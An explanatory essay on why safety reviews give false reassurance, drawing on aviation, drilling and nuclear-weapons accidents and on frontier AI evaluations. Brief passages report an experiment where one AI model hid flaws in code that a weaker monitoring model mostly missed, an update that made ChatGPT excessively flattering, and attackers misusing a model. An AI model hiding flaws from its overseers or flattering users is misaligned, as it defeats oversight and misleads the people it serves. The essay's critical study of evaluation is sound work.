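# Why safety reviews and certifications can give false reassurance about complex systems

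## What a safety review claims, and how much a pass should reassure

A safety review is an organised examination of whether a system is safe enough to use. The system's makers, its users or outsiders may carry it out. Aircraft, reactors, dams and nuclear weapons all go through such reviews, and AI companies and government institutes now test the most capable AI models for a similar purpose. Most people who depend on the outcome never see the evidence behind it; an airline passenger knows, at most, that an authority approved the aircraft.

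Safety reviews catch many faults before they can hurt anyone. But in a number of well-documented disasters, a system failed in a way that an earlier review had appeared to rule out. Those reviews gave false reassurance, meaning more confidence in a system's safety than the evidence supported. How much a pass should reassure depends on what the reviewers did, what they claimed, and how likely they were to notice a serious fault.

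### The kinds of review

| Kind | What the reviewers do | Who mainly relies on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Read drawings, specifications and analyses in search of mistakes, usually before anyone builds the system | Designers and the managers who decide whether to go on |
| Test | Run the system, or a part of it, under set conditions and measure what happens | Designers, and regulators who accept the results as evidence |
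| Inspection | Examine a product, process or installation and compare it with requirements, partly by professional judgement | Manufacturers, owners and operators |
| Probabilistic risk assessment | Calculate the probability of an accident from the estimated failure rates of parts and people, often with a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause it) | Managers and regulators who decide which risks to accept |
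| Safety case | Set out a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use | Whoever gives permission to operate |
| Certification | Formally state, as an authorised body, that the system meets a stated standard | Buyers, operators and the public |

Anyone may run a test, but under the international vocabulary that the Standards Portal reproduces, certification has to come from a third party. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a third party as an independent body with no interest in the dealings between maker and buyer. In practice, one kind of assessment builds on another. For example, an authority that certifies an aircraft mostly reads analyses and test reports that the manufacturer and its suppliers wrote.

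AI evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it tends to behave, belong in the table's second row. The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, 2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, listed four kinds: automated question sets; "red-teaming", in which experts try to draw out harmful abilities and break the model's safeguards; studies of how much more the model helps a would-be attacker than a web search does; and tests of the model as a semi-autonomous agent. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that developers can use the results to repair safeguards, and decision-makers can use them to judge whether the safeguards suffice.

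### "Meets the standard", "no fault was found" and "is safe"

These three statements sound alike in a press release, and they need quite different evidence.

US aviation law requires separate findings on compliance and safety, which suggests that its drafters did not consider compliance enough to establish safety. Before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new type of aircraft, it must find that the design meets the airworthiness requirements or makes up for any shortfall in an equivalent way. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe. Both requirements appear in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) and remain in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition.

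Boeing's 737 MAX is the obvious example of a system that passed its safety review but was not safe. The FAA certified it in March 2017. One crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, both Boeing and the FAA still suggested afterwards that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, called the aircraft "compliant and not safe" (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*). In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in critical software, place the error early in the process, when the engineers did not deal with the likelihood and dangers of a fault in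 one sensor, which measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Checking a design against its requirements does little to catch a hazard that the requirements omit.

How much "no fault was found" should reassure us depends on how good the search was. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what was measured ("we ran these tests and saw no errors") from the claim people want to use ("the software has no such defect"). Inferring the second from the first requires a theory of why the tests would have exposed the defect. For AI models, that theory is mostly missing. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluators can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. In their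 example, GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type in one benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding (the surrounding software that supplies tools and structure), it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

The strongest claim a review can make is that a system is safe, but that claim has a definite meaning only for a specified use and surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that this is why the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed use or surroundings, so its evaluators start in a weaker position than aircraft certifiers. The AI Safety Institute acknowledged that its evaluations were not comprehensive safety assessments and that it did not aim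 to designate any system as "safe". Readers who treat a published evaluation as a safety certificate are therefore assuming something the evaluators declined to claim.

### What a pass is worth

Bloomfield and Rushby want evaluators to ask how much a piece of evidence adds to what they already believed, and whether it would fit the opposite claim just as well. Evaluators can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The calculation uses two numbers: the chance of a serious fault before the review, and the detection rate, which is the probability that a review finds a serious fault if one is there.

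Take 1,000 systems, of which 100 have a serious fault, and assume for simplicity that sound systems always pass. Reviewers with a 50% detection rate catch 50 of the faulty systems and pass the other 50 along with the 900 sound ones. So 50 of the 950 systems that passed are faulty, or about 5.3%. Reviewers with a 95% detection rate let only 5 faulty systems through, and 5 out of 905 is about 0.55%. In general, with a prior chance *p* and a detection rate *d*, the chance of a fault after a pass is

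*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Both groups of reviewers would report a pass, but a pass from the 50% reviewers leaves nearly ten times as much risk as one from the 95% reviewers. The chance of a fault before the review also matters, so a good review of a dubious design can justify about as much confidence as a mediocre review of a trusted one. If half of the systems had been faulty to begin with, a pass from the 95% reviewers would still leave a 4.8% chance of a fault, about as much as a pass from the 50% reviewers leaves in the original example.

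Repeating a test until it passes can greatly reduce its detection rate without anyone noticing. Suppose a test catches a fault half of the time, and the team runs it up to four times and accepts the first pass. If the attempts are independent, a faulty system gets through about 94% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 9.4%. Something like this happened in 2010 on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. The crew ran a pressure test on the cement that sealed the well, and three attempts gave bad readings. They explained these away, ran a changed version of the test and took it as a success. The well then blew out, killing 11 people.

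If nobody has measured a review's detection rate, the chance that a fault remains after a pass cannot be calculated precisely. In the example, it could be anywhere from practically zero to 10%, which is the chance if the reviewers would have missed everything. An estimate based on a guessed detection rate is only as good as the guess. Most reviews have no measured detection rate. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, report that there is very little evidence on how well methods of safety analysis work, and that the existing evidence suggests the results vary greatly with who does the analysis. Detection rates can in principle be measured by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers find. Redwood Research did this in a small experiment in which one AI model hid flaws in code and a weaker model missed about half of them.

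### Probative blindness

The worst case is a review with a detection rate near zero that people still find reassuring. Rae and Alexander call this probative blindness, in which the activity gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". They trace it to the double purpose of much safety work, which is both assessment, an attempt to learn how safe the system is, and assurance, an attempt to demonstrate safety to somebody else. Customers and regulators reasonably ask for the demonstration. The danger comes when the participants forget that the work could turn up bad news, and even plan the schedule on the assumption that it won't.

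Their clearest case is the battery of the Boeing 787. In January 2013 one of these lithium-ion batteries caught fire in a parked aircraft in Boston, and nine days later another failed in flight. Both times a short circuit in one cell caused overheating that spread to neighbouring cells. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had tested for this in 2006. Its engineers drove a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit, and from that single documented test they concluded that the damage would not spread. But they had used a development unit instead of the final design, and had not run the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature. GS Yuasa also put each finished battery through a CT scanner to look for debris and wrinkles inside the cells. Accident investigators later found that the scanner's resolution settings were too coarse to show either, so its detection rate for these defects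 was about zero. Passing the scan still made each battery look a little more trustworthy.

Thales, which designed the subsystem, used GS Yuasa's figures in its probabilistic risk assessment. Boeing then used Thales's analysis, and FAA engineers reviewed Boeing's. All four organisations therefore relied on the same nail test, so their approvals were not four separate chances to catch the fault. Passing two independent reviews that each catch half of all faults would cut a 10% chance of a fault to 2.7%. If both reviews miss the same faults, the chance falls only to 5.3%, the same as after one review.

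Safety work can even cause people to lose knowledge they already had. When the Australian government funded a large home insulation program in 2009, industry representatives warned its officials about untrained installers and about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation. The officials and their consultants then held risk workshops, but the resulting risk register omitted training and workplace safety, and four installers later died.

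Rae and Alexander propose several causes of false reassurance. The organisation may already believe that the system is safe, or care more about compliance than about risk. It may count finding no problems as success, and its managers may want a definite answer. The analysts may lack skill or time, or work apart from the designers. It may also be too late and too expensive to fix any problems they find. Many organisations that have never had a serious accident would recognise several of these causes.

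### Why the known cases cannot show how often reviews mislead

If these conditions are so common, they must also be present around many reviews that turned out fine, and we cannot tell how many by studying only disasters. Rae and Alexander studied four major accidents, which they chose because the published accounts already described mistaken beliefs about safety. They accepted the investigators' causal claims at face value, and they offer their list of causes as cautious hypotheses.

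Studying only accidents can badly distort our view of how well reviews work, as the 1,000 systems show. Suppose that only systems that pass review go into service, and that investigators look only at those that later have an accident because of a serious fault. They will find a failed review behind every accident, whether reviewers catch 50% of faults or 95%. They won't see the faults that reviewers caught, because those led to design changes and not to public inquiries.

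Nobody's beliefs change much when a sound system passes a good test or when a faulty system passes a useless one. Rae and Alexander could tell these cases apart only because an accident had already exposed the fault.

Some reviews have a good record. Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step in which engineers check that the system satisfies its safety requirements. Verification uses elementary but slow and expensive methods, mainly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. The accidents came from wrong or missing requirements. If that is right, one step of a review can be very reliable while another misses errors that cause disasters, and it took long experience of accidents to learn which was which. AI evaluators have no comparable record, and Bloomfield and Rushby think current evaluation methods, which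 probe a model from outside without a detailed understanding of how it works, give "very low confidence".

Rae and Alexander suggest studying safety work where no accident has happened and counting how often it changes a design. Someone who has to judge a single review can do a modest version of this by asking what serious fault these reviewers last found, and what happened next. The other questions are best taken in this order:

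1. Did the reviewers conclude that the system meets a standard, that they found no fault, or that it is safe for a stated use?
2. How likely were they to find a serious fault, and has anyone measured this?
3. Which accidents did they consider, and which did they leave out?
4. If they gave a probability of an accident, where did the numbers come from?
5. How much testing lies behind a clean record, and how closely did the tests resemble real use?
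6. Did the people or the AI model under test know that it was a test?
7. Did the reviewers examine the whole system, with its safeguards, warning systems and operators, or only some of its parts?
8. Who chose the reviewers, who paid them, and who decided what they could see?
9. Does the argument for safety survive a serious attempt to refute it?
10. Has the system or its use changed since the approval, and did anyone act on the warnings that came in afterwards?

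## Checking which accidents the review considered

Before reviewers can judge whether a system is safe enough, they need a list of the ways it could cause harm. They compile it from past accidents, checklists, and meetings in which designers and operators ask what could go wrong. Two methods make the search more orderly. In a failure modes and effects analysis, engineers take each part in turn, ask how it could fail, and trace the consequences. With a fault tree, they work backwards from an accident to its possible causes.

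The later steps of a review depend on its list of possible accidents. Engineers design safeguards against the hazards on the list, test teams try to reproduce them, and analysts add up their probabilities. Suppose the analysts list ten possible accidents with a combined probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, but miss an eleventh with a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year. The true risk is then about a hundred times the reported one, and more careful work on the first ten won't reveal the error. Omitting the eleventh accident has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero, even if nobody claims it is impossible.

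US nuclear weapons are the best-documented example, because the government has released both its early assurances and much of the later engineering work that undermined them.

### The assurances of 1957 and 1958

In 1957 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson called the possibility of a nuclear explosion from an accidental impact or fire "virtually non-existent". Early the next year the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency responsible for building the weapons, called it "so remote as to be negligible". According to a newspaper account of their statement, *Report On Dangers Of Nuclear Weapon Mishap*, they pointed out that they had moved nuclear weapons for 12 years with only a few accidents and no nuclear explosion.

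But much of that record came from a different kind of weapon. Early bombs could not produce a nuclear explosion until crews inserted the fissile material, which they kept apart from the high explosive until shortly before use. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, the weapons laboratory responsible for the electrical systems, calls these older weapons inherently safe until assembled. That description did not fit sealed-pit weapons, which arrived in the late 1950s with the fissile material built in.

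The Joint Chiefs of Staff considered the new design in March 1958 and called the risk of an accidental detonation a "negligible factor", because it would take four separate control mechanisms to detonate a weapon. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified records, includes their papers in *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014).

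That summer, officers asked President Eisenhower for permission to fly sealed-pit weapons on Strategic Air Command (SAC) bombers. The transcript, *Briefing for the President on SAC Operations with Sealed-Pit Weapons* (1958), sets out their reasoning. Before take-off, the crew would check that the weapon's safety switch was set to safe. A locked pin would hold the bomb in its rack, and the release controls would stay off. The weapon could not arm unless it left the aircraft. A nuclear explosion would require all these safeguards to fail "on the same flight through human error or mechanical failure", and the officers told Eisenhower that the probability of this approached zero.

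The officers had also considered crashes. A fire or impact might set off the high explosive, but they said the weapons were one-point safe, meaning that an explosion starting at a single point would not produce a nuclear one. They put the probability of a nuclear detonation in a crash at "essentially zero". They also mentioned that nobody had flown complete, war-ready weapons before, so the 12 years of safe transport had barely tested what they were proposing.

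Censors removed several paragraphs before releasing the transcript. The remaining text describes the safeguards as separate obstacles and includes no case in which an aircraft's breakup in flight defeats several of them at once. SAC began its first airborne alert test on 15 September, according to the National Security Archive.

Other officials considered more kinds of accident. AEC chairman Lewis Strauss warned in 1958 that a crash could scatter plutonium and force an evacuation and clean-up. A 1959 Sandia survey, apparently drafted by a young physicist named Carl Carlson, covered hazards ranging from equipment failure to sabotage and an "overzealous" officer. Carlson had to press reluctant armed services for accident data, and he recommended that the Defense Department report every accident and incident to the AEC. Robert Peurifoy, who later directed weapon development at Sandia, recalled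 that he did not know about many accidents because he had no access to the information. Past accidents are the obvious starting point for a list of hazards, so secrecy left analysts with an incomplete list from the start.

A competent inspection can also be nearly irrelevant if it covers too narrow a list of accidents. On 3 June 1960 a BOMARC air-defence missile site in New Jersey passed an inspection of its procedures for handling and protecting nuclear warheads. Four days later, high-pressure helium from the missile's fuelling process burst in one of the shelters and started a fire that engulfed a missile (National Security Archive, 2010). The crew may well have been following every warhead procedure correctly when the fire started.

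### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

On 24 January 1961, the right wing of a B-52 on airborne alert failed structurally near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two hydrogen bombs, each with a yield of about 4 megatons, fell out as the plane broke apart.

In a deliberate drop, cords attached to the aircraft would pull safety pins out of the bomb as it fell away, and a generator would begin to supply power. The aircraft's break-up pulled the same cords. The first bomb's parachute then opened, its battery came on, and it went through nearly all of its normal arming sequence. The National Security Archive (2022) published two Sandia reports from the following month, and both found that a single arm/safe switch, still in the safe position, had prevented a detonation.

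The second bomb's parachute did not open, so a timer never started the high-voltage battery, and the bomb broke up when it hit the ground. The impact turned its arm/safe switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts needed to carry the current.

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later said that the country had escaped a nuclear explosion "by the slightest margin of chance, literally the failure of two wires to cross". Jones, a Sandia safety supervisor quoted in *Document Reveals 1961 Nuclear Close Call Over North Carolina*, thought it credible that the break-up could have caused a short circuit to the first bomb's switch and set the bomb off. The National Security Archive, however, notes that this switch worked exactly as designed and that the second bomb was not close to detonation.

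The two sides mostly agree on what happened and disagree about how far anyone should have trusted the switch. According to one former Sandia engineer, switches of this type had operated by accident in some thirty other incidents. That is worrying, but we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many times the switches didn't operate. McNamara's "two wires" claim probably goes further than the evidence supports. The 1958 argument is weaker still, because it assumed that several obstacles would have to fail separately, and one accident had removed nearly all of them together.

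Two more crashes exposed a different gap. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with another aircraft near Palomares in Spain, killing seven airmen. Three of its bombs fell on land and one fell into the sea. The high explosive in two of the bombs detonated and contaminated a village with plutonium. On 21 January 1968 a cabin fire forced a B-52 crew to bail out near Thule in Greenland. The Black Vault's *1968 Thule Air Base B-52 Crash with 4 Hydrogen Bombs On Board* describes how the aircraft hit the sea ice, the high explosive detonated, and radioactive material spread.

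In the two crashes, high explosive went off in six bombs without causing a nuclear explosion. This is evidence for the one-point safety that the officers had described to Eisenhower, but it is also the kind of accident Strauss had warned about. In the released part of the briefing, the officers counted the high explosive only as a small addition to the burning fuel. According to a handwritten note, only 10% of SAC's weapons would contain any plutonium by the end of fiscal 1959, so leaving plutonium out may have seemed reasonable at the time. The stockpile changed afterwards, so nobody could use a list drawn up in 1958 to predict what would happen to the bombs in service in 1968.

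### What Sandia found when it burned the parts

After Thule, the Defense Department set stricter safety requirements, and Sandia created a nuclear safety department under an engineer named William Stevens. His staff and the laboratory's materials specialists then heated, burned and crushed weapon components to see whether the parts would fail as everyone expected (Stevens, 2001, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*).

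Designers and reviewers had assumed that soldered joints would separate in a fire and break the circuit, and that a short circuit to ground would make the weapon a dud. Donnell writes that no technical work supported either assumption.

From 1969 to 1971 the teams worked mainly with bare materials, such as the plastic insulation on copper wires. When this plastic got hot enough without oxygen, it decomposed permanently and its electrical resistance collapsed, so the charred insulation could carry current.

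Over the next year and a half they turned to complete components, including printed circuit boards that manufacturers had set in plastic for protection. With each plastic, engineers had to expect short circuits between neighbouring circuits within a certain range of temperatures and heating times. Stan Spray, who led the testing, later specified that the plastic around the boards had begun to conduct, though accounts of the work often say the boards themselves did.

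The teams also sent a very high current through the ground circuit of a board used in the W72, a new warhead for the Walleye glide bomb. Charring and splattered metal connected circuits that the designers had kept apart, so a short to ground could cause further faults. Sandia urged the government to halt production and recall the five or so warheads already built, and its engineers added fuses to prevent such currents.

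One heat-sensitive fuse was supposed to interrupt the current when its solder melted, but in the tests the molten solder could flow back into place and reconnect the wires.

Donnell concludes that electricity already present in a weapon could reach the circuits that charge it for firing. A circuit diagram shows the connections the designers intended, but a fire can create others. This showed that reviewers had counted some dangerous failures as safe, though it did not show how likely a detonation had been in any particular crash.

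Adding the new failures to the analysts' fault trees may not have been practical. Stevens's staff tried something similar in a study called Project HOTPOINT. To avoid secrecy restrictions, they invented an electric stove with switches roughly like those in early nuclear weapons. They then used Sandia's fastest scientific computer to search for every way the stove could malfunction dangerously. The first runs suggested far more failure paths than anyone could examine.

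### Whether readers notice what is missing

An incomplete list would do less harm if its readers allowed for what was missing. In *Fault Trees*, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people do this. They gave participants a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. It had six specific branches and a seventh for "all other problems". The six were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and mischief or vandalism. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

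Other participants saw a tree from which the experimenters had removed three specific branches. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so these participants should have given that branch a much higher estimate.

| Tree that participants saw | Average share for "all other problems" | Share it should have had, going by the full-tree estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 7.8% | 7.8% |
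| Without starting system, ignition and mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% |

In the first pruned group, the share rose by about 6 percentage points when it should have risen by 39. The second group made a little over a quarter of the necessary correction, even though its tree omitted the battery, which the full-tree group had considered the most common cause. Asking people to think about what was missing helped only partly. Experienced car mechanics also underestimated the missing causes, so the problem was not just ignorance about cars. People also judged a branch more important when it was split into two. Whoever draws the tree can therefore shift readers' estimates without changing any facts.

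Hirt and Castellan argued in 1988 that people may have filed the missing causes under the remaining branches, for example by counting some ignition faults as battery faults. If so, the participants forgot fewer causes than the results suggest. Even so, they thought the tree in front of them covered most of what could go wrong, and a manager reading a neat diagram in a safety review could easily make the same mistake.

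### A design for accidents nobody listed

Some accidents are too unusual for any list of foreseen accidents to include. On 8 December 1964, at an air base in Indiana, jet blast from the aircraft ahead helped push a B-58 bomber off an icy taxiway. Its landing gear passed over a light fitting, grazed a concrete base and struck a concrete manhole box. The bomber caught fire, and parts of the five nuclear weapons on board burned. An analyst might have listed "fire on the taxiway", but probably not that series of impacts followed by a fire. Donnell concludes that designers should assume heat, crushing, shock and stray electricity will occur in the same accident, possibly in the worst order.

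By 1970 the engineers in Stevens's department had given up trying to predict everything a weapon might do in a fire. They set out instead to build one whose behaviour they could state beforehand and then check. Donnell calls the goal "assured safety", meaning that the weapon should stay safe in any accident, including those its designers never considered. Assured safety rests on three principles.

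The first is isolation. Designers enclose the parts essential to a nuclear detonation in an "exclusion region", behind barriers that keep electrical energy out. Energy can enter only through special switches called strong links, which stay locked and should survive severe conditions.

Incompatibility means that the strong links should respond only to something an accident is very unlikely to produce. The Goldsboro accident had shown that falling from a bomber did not meet this requirement, since a bomb falls in much the same way whether or not anyone meant to drop it. The engineers therefore added a unique electrical signal, a pattern indicating that a person intends to use the weapon.

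The third principle, inoperability, deals with accidents so severe that the barriers fail. Designers include a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails permanently under less stress than the strong links can survive, such as a capacitor that stops working at a lower temperature. As a fire heats the weapon, the weak link should fail before the strong links do, leaving the weapon unable to detonate. The weak and strong links have to sit close together, or a fire on one side could destroy a strong link while the weak link stayed cool.

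This is a much better answer than a longer list. Reviewers no longer have to imagine how a bomber might leave a taxiway, as long as the weak link fails first under whatever heat and impact the accident produces. But the approach still depends on several assumptions.

- **The order of failure is right.** Designers choose the weak link's materials for well-understood properties such as melting temperature. But Donnell defines it as failing predictably in *specific* abnormal environments. Engineers have replaced a list of accidents with a shorter list of stresses, and they could still miss a stress or a combination.
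- **The hardware matches the design.** Testing a part under accident conditions often destroys it, and Donnell says that no number of such tests could cover the possible accidents. The argument therefore depends on close control of manufacturing.
- **The strong links fail independently.** The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), by an expert panel, credits each strong link with isolating the warhead to better than one part in a thousand, and two together with meeting the official one-in-a-million limit. One of the two responds to the motion of flight. An accidental fall might supply that motion, and the weapon would then depend mainly on the other.
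- **Stray electricity is the danger.** Strong and weak links do not stop high explosive from burning or scattering plutonium. For that, designers need other measures, such as less sensitive explosives. In 2011 there was still no design requirement for an accident that set off the explosive at several points at once, although designers did have to evaluate the possibility.

The panel also gives a reason to distrust the models behind the list. For years, analysts had simulated accidental explosions in two dimensions. When faster computers allowed three-dimensional calculations in the late 1980s, some of the same warheads turned out to pose a greater risk of accidental detonation than anyone had believed. The panel recommended permanent "red teams", with no members from the weapon's development team, to search for dangers that others had overlooked.

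Donnell concedes that some aspects of a design can never be as perfect as "assured safety" implies. US standards require protection in "credible" abnormal environments, so somebody has to decide which environments are credible before any calculation starts. During development, the military customer and the designers negotiate a document that sets out the conditions a weapon must survive.

### The risks on the AI lists

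AI developers make a similar choice when they decide which dangers to test for. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 12 companies with frontier AI safety frameworks, which describe the tests and safeguards a developer intends to use as its models become more capable. The number of companies with these frameworks more than doubled in 2025.

The lists in the 2025 versions were short and overlapped a good deal. OpenAI tracked help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, and kept cyberattacks under study. Google DeepMind covered weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and also discussed models that might undermine human control.

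Some of the harm so far falls within these lists. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state had used its model to attack about thirty organisations. But much of the harm falls outside them. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models, which anyone can download and alter, have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Families have sued chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides, alleging that conversations with a chatbot contributed to them. None of the three frameworks had a separate category for either kind of harm.

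In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company acknowledged that the update could validate users' doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update had done well in standard tests, and most users in a trial had liked it, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI later explained that its pre-release checks had included no specific test for flattery, so the decision to release the update had in effect treated that risk as zero.

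Developers can reasonably defend their choice of which harms to include. These frameworks are for catastrophes, and companies use content rules, filters and other tests for everyday harms. OpenAI's framework reserves "severe harm" for outcomes such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so harm that reaches one user at a time will rarely qualify. A list should also include accidents that haven't happened yet. In 1958 officials relied on the absence of past explosions, and developers would make much the same mistake if they waited for an AI-assisted biological attack before testing for that risk. But a result below the thresholds gives false reassurance if someone takes it to mean that the system is safe.

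Developers still decide most of what goes on the list. OpenAI wrote its own criteria for which risks to track, and it removed persuasion in the 2025 revision. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the company's leadership decides. Governments have begun to set a minimum. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and asks companies to look for others. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks. It defines these as certain kinds of incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage.

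Outsiders can read these lists and object to them, which gives AI reviewers one advantage over their predecessors of 1958. Otherwise AI reviewers are worse off, because a general-purpose model has no fixed use and no good equivalent of the weak link. The nearest equivalent is removing dangerous knowledge from the training data, so that the model lacks the ability even if every other safeguard fails. Bengio and colleagues consider this promising for complex dangers such as weapons development, but less so for simple ones such as offensive text. Developers also can't be sure of finding every dangerous passage in such large datasets. Attempts to make a finished model "unlearn" something are weaker still, since further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse them. With either method, developers have to decide beforehand which knowledge is dangerous.

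## Checking the stated probability of an accident

Once reviewers have listed the possible accidents, they often estimate how likely each one is, and these estimates can look much more precise than the evidence behind them. A reader can test an estimate by asking whether it is a chance per year, per machine or per accident, what data the analysts used, and how likely an accident is if their analysis is wrong.

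### Per what?

For years the requirements for US nuclear weapons limited the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation to one in a million. Stevens quotes a typical version, which covered storage, transport, handling and maintenance. It didn't specify whether the limit applied to each weapon, each type of weapon or the whole stockpile, or whether it covered a year or a lifetime.

In 1967 Carl Walske, who chaired the Defense Department's liaison committee with the AEC, discussed this with Sandia's engineers. He was worried about the politics if somebody read the limit as applying to each weapon, an awkward but plausible reading. With a round figure of 10,000 weapons, the requirement would then have allowed a national risk of about 1 in 100, which nobody in authority could have accepted. According to declassified figures, the stockpile peaked that year at just over 31,000 weapons, which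 would make the risk about 1 in 32.

The choice of unit matters enormously:

| If "one in a million" means | Risk of an accidental nuclear detonation with 10,000 weapons |
|---|---|
| Per weapon over its lifetime | About 1 in 100 over the life of the stockpile |
| Per weapon per year | About 1 in 100 every year, or 18% over 20 years |
| For the whole stockpile per year | 1 in a million every year |
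| Per weapon in an accident | 1 in 100,000 every year, if ten weapons a year are in accidents |

Sandia's designers had intended the reading in the last row. On 14 March 1968 Walske issued standard wording that settled which reading applied. It limited the probability of a premature detonation in normal storage and operation to one in a billion per warhead over its lifetime. In an abnormal environment, such as a fire or crash, the limit was one in a million per warhead for each accident or exposure. For 10,000 weapons, the first limit allows a total risk of about 1 in 100,000, which Stevens thought was probably acceptable.

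This was an improvement because engineers now knew what they had to achieve. But the limits cover only malfunctions of the warhead's own components while it receives only specified signals, such as those for monitoring. They would not cover an aircraft fault that sent the bomb an arming signal. The accident limit also applies to each weapon once an accident has happened, so the yearly risk depends on how many accidents there are and how many weapons are in each. The Thule crash involved four bombs, so the limit would have allowed a risk of about four in a million for that crash alone.

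Walske wrote in his covering letter that, based on informal discussions with AEC and laboratory staff, he understood the standards would not add to the time or cost of developing weapons. That could have been reasonable if existing designs already met the limits, but Sandia had not yet done the burning and crushing tests that soon upset its assumptions about how weapon circuits fail. Stevens recalls that Sandia's managers discussed the new numbers at length, although no record shows what they concluded. When a required probability is made a thousand times smaller at no expected extra cost, reviewers should ask what will change in the hardware.

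### From what data?

Nobody can measure a probability of one in a billion directly, because testing would take too long. Analysts instead estimate how often individual parts fail and multiply those estimates.

Multiplying in this way is correct only if the failures are independent. A weapon's two strong links, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure, meet the one-in-a-million limit only on that assumption. If one in every hundred failures of one link has a cause that also disables the other, such as a manufacturing mistake, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 91,000. That is eleven times the limit, even though the estimate for each link is still correct.

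Stevens came to distrust such calculations while listening to colleagues who had to study military contractors' fault trees. The contractors usually claimed overall probabilities of one in ten billion or less, which no failure records could have supported. He and a colleague at Sandia's Livermore site agreed not to attach probabilities to their own safety analyses. His distrust was a main reason for the search that led to strong and weak links. He wanted hardware that he could put on a table for sceptics to challenge.

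The best-known attempt to do the calculation properly is the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and published. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people over three years. They began with event trees, which trace what could follow an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, depending on whether each safety system works. They then used fault trees to estimate how likely each system was to fail, drawing on records of pump, pipe and valve failures and estimates of how often operators and maintenance crews make mistakes.

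Rasmussen's team estimated the chance that a reactor's core would melt at 1 in 20,000 per year. For the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year, or about 14% over 30 years. They expected most core melts to kill nobody soon afterwards. They put the chance of an accident with 1,000 or more early deaths at one in a million per year for all 100 reactors together, the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many people in a US population centre. That comparison left out later deaths from cancer. They believed their probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction.

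### What the Lewis review found

In 1977 the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. Its members included past critics, past defenders and people who had not taken a side. In the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the study's method. They could not tell whether its probability of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that its range of error was too narrow.

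Control rods shut a reactor down when they slide into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted to estimate the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. If the rods failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a trillion. If 1% of single failures also disabled the neighbouring rods, it would be one in a million.

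So the answer depended almost entirely on how often failures occurred together, which the analysts had little evidence about. They treated the two results as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which was one in a billion. An ordinary average of the bounds is about one in two million, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". They also thought the lower bound was absurdly low, since it assumed that the rods had no common causes of failure.

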